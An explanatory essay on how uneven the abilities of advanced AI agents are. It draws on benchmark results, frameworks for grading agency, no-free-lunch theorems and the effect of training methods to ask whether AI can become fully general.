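# Specialised or general: how uneven the abilities of advanced AI agents will be, and what that means for risk

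## What makes an AI agent specialised or general

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with limited step-by-step direction from a person. A program that plays Go is one, and so is a language model connected to a web browser and told to book a train. Agents differ greatly in what they can do, and a single agent may do one kind of work superbly and another badly. Nobody knows whether this unevenness will last as the systems improve, or whether advanced agents will become competent at nearly everything. The answer affects how much work people can hand over to them and what sort of harm one agent, or several together, could do.

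GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrates the unevenness. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 100 everyday tasks based on requests to personal assistants, such as picking a restaurant when saved listings and emails conflict. The model passed 62.5% of its attempts, and a later release, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 58.8%.

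The two tests measure success differently, which explains some of the gap. An attempt on ShellBench passes only if it meets all of the task's criteria, typically seven or eight. More than half of the criteria concern safety, such as keeping private information out of a reply. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts across all models chose the right venue, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because the answer did not name the files behind the choice, which the user had asked for. So a low pass rate can result from missed details as well as an inability to work out the answer. It is still odd that a model can solve nearly all of a set of problems that would defeat most mathematicians, yet fail at errands more than a third of the time.

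Four terms help to describe this kind of pattern. A domain is a family of tasks or environments that call on similar skills, such as software, Go or negotiation. A competence profile sets out how well one system performs in each of a stated list of domains. Generality is the breadth of domains in which a system reaches a stated level of performance, so a claim that some system is "general" is incomplete until someone supplies both the list and the level. Jaggedness means large differences in one system's performance across tasks that people find about equally hard. (Mathematics against errands is a more extreme case, since the model does better at the work that people find far harder.)

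The phrase "jagged intelligence" comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to a note in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026). A related phrase, the "jagged technological frontier", comes from a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Gans (2026) stresses in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that the unevenness can be very local. A model can answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same, and a small change of wording or formatting can flip the result. This complicates the idea of a competence profile, because a score for "coding" is an average over many coding tasks and may not show the ones a model does badly.

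### Three meanings of "specialised"

People apply the word "specialised" to three different situations, and an argument that holds for one of them may fail for the others.

Some AI systems are built for a narrow purpose. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned from professional games and from playing against itself, and it can only play Go. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, call such systems specialist agents and contrast them with generalist agents, which can adapt to many tasks and environments. A specialist is a system that its developers built or trained for one domain or a few related ones, while a generalist is one they trained to work across many, even if it isn't equally good in all of them.

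Other systems are broad but uneven, and these attract most of the current interest. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores that the research group Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks. Astra had the highest overall score, 166, against 164 for its rival Claude Fable 5.1. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Astra is better described as a generalist that is especially strong in mathematics than as a mathematics specialist, because it also ranks near the top in software engineering.

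A broad system can also be given a narrow role. A shop can give a general model its returns policy and access to its order database, and call the result a customer-service agent. Researchers do the same in tests. τ-bench, one of the benchmarks that Koc and colleagues compare with their own, places an agent in a customer-service role under a written policy. The instructions and permissions make such an agent narrow, but the underlying model can still write software or discuss Kant. The role doesn't have to suit the model's strengths either, since a business may well choose a model for its price and use it for something it does poorly.

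One way to tell the cases apart is by what it would take to undo the narrowness. Getting AlphaGo to write a poem would require building a different system. Improving a generalist's weak areas takes more training or better tools, and may not succeed. If an agent is narrow only because of its assigned role, a few edits to a text file can change that. Anyone who relies on an agent staying narrow therefore needs to know which kind of narrowness it has. A general model that a hospital has trained further on its own records is a borderline case, because it keeps some of its breadth and probably loses some.

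### Agency comes in degrees

Few philosophers who write about AI would treat "agent" as a yes-or-no label. Dung proposes in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that agency has five dimensions, each of which a system can have to a minimal or a high degree.

Goal-directedness is the most basic of them. A system is minimally goal-directed if it reliably seeks out or maintains certain states, so that people can predict its behaviour better by ascribing goals to it. For example, assuming that a chess engine is trying to capture the queen helps people predict its moves, whereas ascribing goals to a pocket calculator doesn't help. A highly goal-directed system must represent how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and choose on that basis rather than out of habit, repeating whatever has tended to work.

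Autonomy begins with the ability to start acting unprompted. Animals can do this, but ChatGPT does nothing until someone types. A system becomes more autonomous as it relies more on what it has learned about the world and less on what its designers put in.

Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without going through someone else. On Dung's account, a bare language model has none, because it produces text that a person then has to act on. An agent in a video game has only a little, because the world it affects is virtual. A robot that pursues its goals in the physical world without help or supervision would have a great deal.

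Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead. In its minimal form, a system has learned to aim at outcomes because of what they make possible later (their instrumental value). Systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) can plan in this minimal sense, because their training favours total reward over immediate reward.

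Dung uses "intentionality" to mean the ability to act for reasons. Dung suggests that a system has this ability if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether less sophisticated capacities would also be enough.

Without some minimal goal-directedness a system is no agent at all, in Dung's view. A robot that picked its movements at random might start itself and knock things over, but to no purpose. The other four dimensions are conceptually independent of one another, so a system can be high on any of them and low on the rest. This has a consequence for comparisons. Write a₁ to a₅ for system A's degrees on the five dimensions and b₁ to b₅ for system B's. Then A has more agency than B outright only if

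aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one i.

If agent A is better at planning and agent B has greater efficacy, neither has more agency, and we can only usefully say which one leads on each. Mathematicians call this a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked.

Dung's choice of five dimensions is open to dispute. Chai and Railton also treat an agent as a point in a space with several dimensions, but they name seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They place a robot vacuum cleaner, or a sponge larva looking for a place to settle on a reef, low in that space. Neither list includes breadth. A system could in principle score high on everything Dung names and still do only one job, so we cannot tell how specialised an agent is from a theory of agency alone.

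### Four systems on four scales

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality (breadth). They call a system's four grades together its agentic profile.

Autonomy (A) follows the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. At A.1 the system does a single task automatically, and at A.2 it does a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over. At A.3 it does most tasks by itself but needs a person's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it operates without any oversight.

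The grade for efficacy (E) combines how much the agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. The grades in the efficacy matrix can be calculated by scoring each factor from 1 to 3, adding the two scores and subtracting one. The agent's impact scores 1 if it is constrained, 2 if intermediate and 3 if comprehensive. The environment scores 1 if it is simulated, 2 if the agent influences the real world only through people, and 3 if the agent acts physically. A constrained agent in a simulation therefore gets E.1, and an agent with comprehensive control of a physical setting gets E.5. A system that can only observe gets E.0 in any environment.

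At the lowest level of goal complexity (GC), an agent pursues a single goal directly (GC.1). At successively higher levels, it pursues a single goal through a complicated sequence of actions (GC.2), breaks goals into subgoals (GC.3), must balance and order many subgoals (GC.4), and generates its own goals without limit (GC.5). Generality (G) rises from one task (G.1) to a group of closely related tasks (G.2), several domains that need different cognitive abilities (G.3), most human cognitive domains (G.4), and all of them (G.5).

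Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without help, but people start and end its games, and its moves affect only the board. Waymo's car gets a high grade for efficacy because its actions have physical effects that nobody can simply reset. It also gets a high grade for goal complexity because it has to balance safety, speed, traffic rules and passenger comfort. Its generality stays at G.2 because all of these goals are part of driving.

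Dung's rule for comparing agents was meant for different dimensions, but it also works on this table. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 because it equals or beats each of them on every scale. Waymo's car ranks above AlphaGo. Even with only four systems, the other three pairs, half of the total, have no ranking for which is "more of an agent". Waymo's car equals or beats both language models on everything except generality, and AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 only on autonomy.

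The grades also reveal little about how well a system acts. AlphaGo played Go better than any human, but nothing in its row records this beyond the word "master" in the definition of G.1. An agentic profile describes how independently, how consequentially and how widely a system acts, so it needs a competence profile alongside it to show how well. An earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, on which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build, rates performance separately from generality.

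Three of the four systems are no longer current, so the table is a record of the period up to early 2025. Agents in late 2026 do much more without a human intermediary. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software. It scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Agents that act in the physical world have advanced more slowly. In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Chai and Railton describe agents that work entirely through software as among the most commercially mature, and robots and autonomous vehicles as still largely in research and early deployment.

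These newer agents are also hard to place on the efficacy scale. An agent that alters a live customer database acts without a human intermediary but touches no physical object, so it fits neither the "mediated" nor the "physical" column well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had the same problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they placed mainly in the mediated column while noting that it could act more directly through other software. The problem is larger now that agents do such work routinely.

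Agents have also become more general. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim for themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the test, states that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. AlphaGo could not transfer its skill to another board game, whereas Astra learns new games, writes software and solves research-level mathematics problems. Whether Astra is G.4 depends on what counts as operating "successfully" in a domain, and a strict grader would cite the errands as evidence against it.

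### One model, several profiles

Efficacy depends partly on where an agent works and what tools it has. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that the same underlying model can have very different agentic profiles in different settings. A language model in a chat window can only advise. If it is given a browser, a payment card and permission to use them, its efficacy rises at once, without any retraining.

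Competence shifts in the same way, sometimes by a large amount. A scaffold, which many developers call a "harness", is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two scaffolds. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets the model carry forward the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a second scaffold, which preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories to fit. The gap was wider at medium reasoning effort, where Astra scored 38.6% with the standard scaffold and 98.4% with the second. The second scaffold also cost less, at about $17,000 against $26,000 at the highest effort setting, presumably because the model could reuse its earlier work.

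OpenAI had noticed the effect some weeks before in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes, retained reasoning and compression. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first. A good part of the trouble was that the models kept losing their earlier reasoning, which someone looking at the leaderboard could easily have mistaken for an inability to learn the game.

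The effect is usually smaller than that. Koc and colleagues ran their errands in five scaffolds, and Astra's pass rate ranged from 55.4% to 65.3%. Across the 18 models tried in all five, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scaffold, with a median spread of 47.9 percentage points between models and 8.3 between scaffolds. Among the five best models, however, the spreads were 7.9 and 9.6 points, so the scaffold mattered at least as much as the model. A competence profile should therefore name the scaffold as well as the model, and a low score in one scaffold is weak evidence that the model would do badly in a better one.

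### Two agents with the same average

Suppose that two agents each attempt tasks in four domains, and that the figures below are their chances of success.

| | Coding | Web research | Negotiation | Laboratory work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two agents have the same average, but A is a clear choice for a company that wants software written and a poor one for a company that needs a negotiator. Statistical measures of spread would also show the difference, but it is already clear from the table.

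Which agent is more general depends on the success rate required. At 0.5, B qualifies in all four domains and A in only two, so B is more general. At 0.7, A still qualifies in two domains but B in none, so A is more general. At 0.9, A qualifies only in coding and B still in none. People who disagree about whether an AI system is "general" may be looking at the same profile of abilities but assuming different required success rates.

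The average also depends on how much each domain counts. The figure of 0.50 gives the four domains equal weight, which seldom matches real work. If seven tasks in ten are coding and each of the other domains supplies one, A succeeds 77% of the time. If laboratory work supplies the seven instead, A succeeds 26% of the time. B stays at 50% in both cases. The average also changes with how the domains are divided. If someone splits coding into two domains and A scores 0.95 in both, A's plain average over the five rises to 0.59, although it can do nothing new. If both agents are available, their owner can send the coding to A and the negotiation to B, which changes the calculation again.

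## Whether any intelligence can be fully general

A fully general agent would do well in every possible domain, not just the four used to compare agents A and B. Some researchers argue that no such agent can exist. If they are right, the abilities of AI agents will always be somewhat uneven. Their argument rests largely on the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

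The best-known result concerns search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, start with a finite set X of places to look and a finite set Y of scores that a place can have. A problem is a function f that gives each place a score, so there are |Y|^|X| possible problems. A search method picks a place, learns its score, and uses everything found so far to pick the next. After m different places it has a list of m scores, d. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two methods a₁ and a₂

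Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over all possible problems f. If every problem is equally likely, then any given list of scores is as likely under one method as under the other. The two methods therefore perform equally well on average, however one grades the lists. This holds even if one of them picks places at random, or looks for the highest point by walking downhill.

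An example with three boxes in a row is small enough to check by hand. Each box holds a coin or nothing, which allows 2³ = 8 arrangements. A player may open two boxes and count the coins. Two players both start with box 1. The "follower" bets that neighbouring boxes are alike, so it opens box 2 after finding a coin and box 3 after finding nothing. The "contrarian" makes the opposite choice for the second box.

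| Boxes 1, 2, 3 (1 = coin) | Follower finds | Contrarian finds |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Both players average one coin because the contents of box 1 carry no information about the other two boxes. Whether or not box 1 holds a coin, four arrangements remain possible, and boxes 2 and 3 each hold a coin in half of them.

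Suppose coins come in clumps, so that box 2 always matches at least one of its neighbours. This rules out 010 and 101. Over the remaining six arrangements, the follower finds seven coins and the contrarian five. But some kinds of structure give neither player an advantage. If the players know only that exactly one box holds a coin (001, 010 or 100), each finds two coins in total over the three arrangements.

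Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all methods tie on a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the places always produces a problem in the set. "Exactly one coin" meets this condition, but the clumped set doesn't, because shuffling 001 can produce 010. Of the 255 non-empty sets of arrangements for three boxes, only 15 are closed, and the share becomes negligible as problems grow. Igel and Toussaint add that the classes of problem people face in practice are unlikely to be closed.

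### Why real problems are different

In 1996 Wolpert published a related theorem about learning from examples. It shows that any learner gets 50% of unseen items right, averaged over every possible way of sorting items into two classes. Machine learning does better than this in practice, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains why.

Their explanation uses Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have a low K because a short program can print them. A typical record of a trillion coin tosses has a K of about a trillion because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. Nearly all possible datasets are like the coin tosses. For a random string of any length, the chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter can produce it is below one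 in 500,000. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, which has no patterns to learn.

Real datasets compress well, and neural networks tend to favour simple patterns even in domains their designers never had in mind. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, rearranged each row into an image, and fed the images to networks designed for computer vision. The images had no visual meaning, but the networks learned enough from them for the researchers to prove useful guarantees about their accuracy on new data. This is good evidence that one kind of learner can serve many fields, but it doesn't show that one trained network can match the best specialist in each.

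Wolpert and Macready had already granted in 1997 that, in practice, some problems are more likely than others. But they argued that this structure helps only if a method's designer knows what it is and builds it in. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert went further and averaged over all possible distributions of problems. He found that all methods again perform equally well on average, because any advantage a method has under some distributions is offset by losses under the others.

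So a successful learner must make assumptions that fit its world, and in that sense every intelligence is specialised. But the assumption that simple patterns are common seems to account for much of a learner's success, and it is extremely broad, fitting both chess and protein chemistry. The theorems don't imply that an agent good at one must be bad at the other.

### A score over every environment

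If problems don't all count equally, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a weighting for all of them at once. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they measure it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter couldn't weight the environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight in the spirit of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

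Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply, and some agents score higher than others. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards in the past. The highest scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward across all the environments it might be in. No computer can run AIXI or calculate K exactly, so the measure defines generality but can't be used as a test.

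The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Suppose that agent S earns 0.9 in an environment with K = 5 and 0.1 in one with K = 10, and that agent T does the reverse. These two environments add 0.9/32 + 0.1/1024 ≈ 0.028 to S's score and 0.1/32 + 0.9/1024 ≈ 0.004 to T's, so S scores about seven times as much as T on them. With equal weights they would tie. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a K above 100, while those at or below 100 determine almost all of the score. An agent could therefore fail in almost every environment with little effect on its score.

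K also depends on the programming language. A language could include a two-bit command for the second environment, which would add one bit to the first. The values of K would then be 2 and 6, and T would lead by 0.227 to 0.039. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but the choice of language can matter greatly in the worst case. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that any computable way of behaving comes arbitrarily close to the maximum score under some choice of language, and that AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. The proof puts most of the weight on an environment that gives an agent no further reward once it departs from the favoured behaviour.

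Such languages are contrived, but there is no agreed way to pick a natural one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the weights. Even without that stronger claim, any single score for generality, like the averages of agents A and B, depends on a judgement about which environments matter.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the human example

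People usually settle that judgement by taking human beings as the model of a general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, rejected this on a podcast in December 2025. He said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion, according to The Decoder's report *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. For example, he said people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

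Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. He called a system general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, the standard idealised model of a computer, is general in this sense, and Hassabis considers brains and large AI models to be approximate Turing machines. He also thought it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

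LeCun and three co-authors answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if the brain does approximate a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, and it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

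Both sides' arguments prove too much. With unlimited time, a program that tried every possible solution in turn would also succeed, and Legg and Hutter had pointed out years earlier that this might take little intelligence. On the other side, most of the possible problems outside LeCun's sliver are the patternless kind that Goldblum and colleagues describe, and being unable to solve them harms nobody. LeCun has better examples in chess and in echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also cite, because both are structured tasks that people do poorly and that a machine or a bat does well. These examples show that humans lack some useful abilities, but not that a single system couldn't have those abilities as well as the human ones.

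### Learning speed in place of breadth

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to drop AGI as its goal. They argue that any replacement should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that existing definitions of AGI don't meet these criteria. One definition requires an AI to do everything computable, which isn't feasible. Another calls an AI general if it matches human beings, which is inconsistent if human beings aren't general. A third requires an AI to outperform people at most paid work, and assessing that would take an ever-growing set of tests.

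Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure progress by how fast the system acquires new skills. This removes the need for a checklist of what the system already knows, but testers must still decide how much weight to give each task. A system might learn board games in minutes and never learn to negotiate, so its measured speed depends on which tasks the testers choose. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the useful tasks to those with "utility" and leave that term for others to define.

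They expect such systems to be specialists, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorems and partly because resources are finite. They argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. This second argument is separate from Wolpert and Macready's theorem, which counts the places a method examines, not the time or energy it uses. The energy argument also assumes that every task needs its own share. When tasks overlap, effort spent on one can reduce the effort needed for another, and experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

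Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. Yet they allow that one system might match the specialists if it specialised internally, for instance by sending each request to a dedicated part of itself. Such a system would be a generalist to its users, so the slogan is better read as advice about design and efficiency. The proposal to build only specialists for safety has different grounds.

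Whether a system that could quickly become a specialist in anything would differ in practice from a general one depends largely on how quickly it could learn. Let N(p, t) be the number of domains, on some agreed list, in which a system reaches success rate p after at most t hours of learning. Definitions of AGI based on what a system can do without further learning concern N(p, 0). Hassabis's argument concerns N as t grows without limit, while Goldfeder and colleagues care about small values of t.

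Imagine a project that needs ten skills, one after another, with eight hours of work for each, and a system that can hold only one skill at a time. If it learns each skill in five minutes, learning adds 50 minutes to 80 hours of work, which its employer will hardly notice. If each skill takes a week of continuous learning, the project takes 22 times as long. Even a fast learner would differ from a system that held all the skills at once. A buyer of laboratory equipment may have to bargain and judge the chemistry in the same conversation. Some skills, such as managing a rare disaster, offer few chances to practise. Safety testers who measured what the system can do today would learn little about what it could do tomorrow.

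GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 already provide some evidence on learning speed. The model outpaced most people at unfamiliar games, which shows fast adaptation, though only within a small family of tasks. This also counts somewhat against the view of Goldfeder and colleagues, who argue that errors compound over long outputs and so doubt that models which generate text piece by piece are a good route to adaptability.

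### What follows for a forecast

None of these arguments rules out a system that outperforms people at every job people do. Those jobs make up a finite list with a great deal of shared structure, so systems that perform equally well on average across all possible problems can still differ on them. A specialist may well keep some advantage over a generalist with the same memory and computing power. But that advantage could be 1% or tenfold, and no theorem gives its size or identifies the domains in which a generalist would lag. Wolpert and Macready's result was already true when the best Go program could play only Go, and it is still true now that one model learns new games and writes software, so people could hardly have used it to predict the change.

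The disputants' forecasts don't follow from their principles either. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, a month after the exchange, Hassabis and LeCun both denied that large language models were a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis, who defends the idea of general intelligence, called the systems of the time "nowhere near" it. A few weeks earlier, his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who devised the universal measure, had said that a "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028.

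According to Park Ji-eun (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24, LeCun said in Seoul that October that AI merely reproduces existing human knowledge except in mathematics and software development, and that it will advance gradually across many fields. Whether these two fields remain exceptions depends on what makes training AI in them different.

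## How training produces uneven competence

Mathematics and programming have three advantages for training over most other work. People have written a great deal about them, a computer can check the results, and a model can practise them without dealing with the outside world. Developers usually train large models in stages, which overlap in practice, and each advantage matters most at a different stage.

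### Learning from text

Training begins with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Most of a model's breadth comes from this stage, since the documents cover almost everything people write about, but they cover some subjects much better than others. They cover programming well, for example, because source code is itself text and programmers also publish explanations, complaints and corrections about it.

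A lot of office work leaves no such record. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, describes a colleague who manages finances for a research centre at Georgetown University. The job involves several awkward web portals, guidance documents that are partly out of date, and knowing whom to call for an exception. Toner argues that nobody could easily paste all this into a model's prompt. For the same reason, not much of it can be in the training data.

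*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) isolates the effect of training data in a toy example. Bhatia trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of new, randomly scrambled boards, but it failed on a board one move from completion. When given a finished board, it kept playing until it lost. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

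The model struggled with boards a child could solve because random boards are almost never that easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million examples would probably include none. Large language models train on far more varied data, and their gaps in ability are seldom so stark.

### Learning from checked results

After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. It is easiest to run with a verifiable reward, a signal from an automatic check such as a unit test or a proof checker. In the simplest version, the reward R is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A popular method called GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and scores attempt i against the rest of its group:

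Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in the failed ones. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the task.

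A model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this kind of training can help, so gaps left by pretraining carry over into the next stage. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, still had a success rate near zero in SciWorld, a text simulation of a science laboratory, even after extensive reinforcement learning. They had to train it on expert demonstrations before reinforcement learning.

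The quality of the check also varies by domain. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a typical range. In mathematics, logic and science, a program can often compare the answer directly with the correct one. For code, it runs the answer against test cases. Where a right answer can take many forms, a second model judges whether the agent's answer means the same as the reference answer. For search tasks, a model trained on comparisons between pairs of responses estimates how good each response is. Using that estimate as the reward will push the agent towards responses the model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

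Some work is even harder to score. Toner mentions business strategy, whose results may take years to appear. Another example is arranging a child's summer around camps, friends and reviews, which doesn't take great intellect but has no obvious reward signal.

### The sim-to-real gap

Many jobs consist of long sequences of actions, and an agent has to learn how the world responds to them. Real practice is slow and mistakes can be expensive, so developers prefer simulated environments. But skills learned in a simulator don't always work outside it, a problem roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) uses this idea to explain why AI has advanced faster in some professions than in others.

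Lee compares two robot skills, walking and hammering a nail. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, gathering what it called years' worth of demonstrations in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. Walking is easier to simulate because, as Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, put it, "the floor doesn't do anything." Hammering is much harder to simulate because the forces and friction between hand and hammer matter, and if the simulation is slightly inaccurate, the robot can learn a technique that works only in the simulator.

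In Go, there is almost no gap between training and real play, because a program practises under the rules of a real match. Programming languages also have exact rules, so a skill that works in training should work on the job. Mathematics became similar with the help of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. But most white-collar professions involve dealing with other people, whom nobody can simulate well. Lee therefore disagrees with the many people who expect massive disruption to reach other professions in 2027 or 2028.

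The conditions that help training don't always occur together. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Work | Written record | Check on the result | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Very large | Fast and mostly exact | Nearly exact |
| Mathematics | Large | Fast and exact | Nearly exact |
| Walking (robot) | Little use | Fast and clear | Good |
| Hammering (robot) | Little use | Fast and clear | Poor |
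| Sales | Partial | Clear but often slow | Poor |
| Legal advice | Large | Slow and often disputed | Poor |

Machines lag at hammering and sales, even though anyone can see whether the nail is in or the customer has paid. Difficulty in checking results therefore can't be the whole reason, and Lee's account helps explain the rest. Better language models haven't solved this problem for robots. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), robotics labs mostly train their own models on their own data, and their progress is only weakly tied to that of the leading AI models.

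Lee's forecast is less well supported than the explanation behind it. He points out that AI hasn't yet transformed law or sales, but slow adoption could be part of the reason. The Information's *'Skeptical' Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents* reports that many executives expect white-collar workers, especially outside software engineering, to need time before they can use the latest tools effectively. That would delay the impact of even a fully competent agent.

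Simulating people also works better for some tasks than for others. In τ-bench, the customer-service test, a language model plays the customer. This may be good enough for practising refunds, but probably not for practising the sale of a company, where the other side has secrets and good reasons to mislead.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

AI research has the opposite problem to sales. An agent can do most of it on a computer, with real code and real data, so training needs no simulator, but there is no quick way to tell whether a research idea was good.

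In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They accept that progress on verifiable tasks has been rapid. For open-ended tasks, they cite an experiment that all three worked on.

In that experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and further credits for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

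The agents did all the engineering without human help. They also proposed research directions much like the human researchers', but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and found nearly all the same failures.

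Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge all this, but the scores were low enough that modest bias would hardly change the verdict. The word "growing" has less support, because an experiment at one point in time can't show a trend, and both models now have successors.

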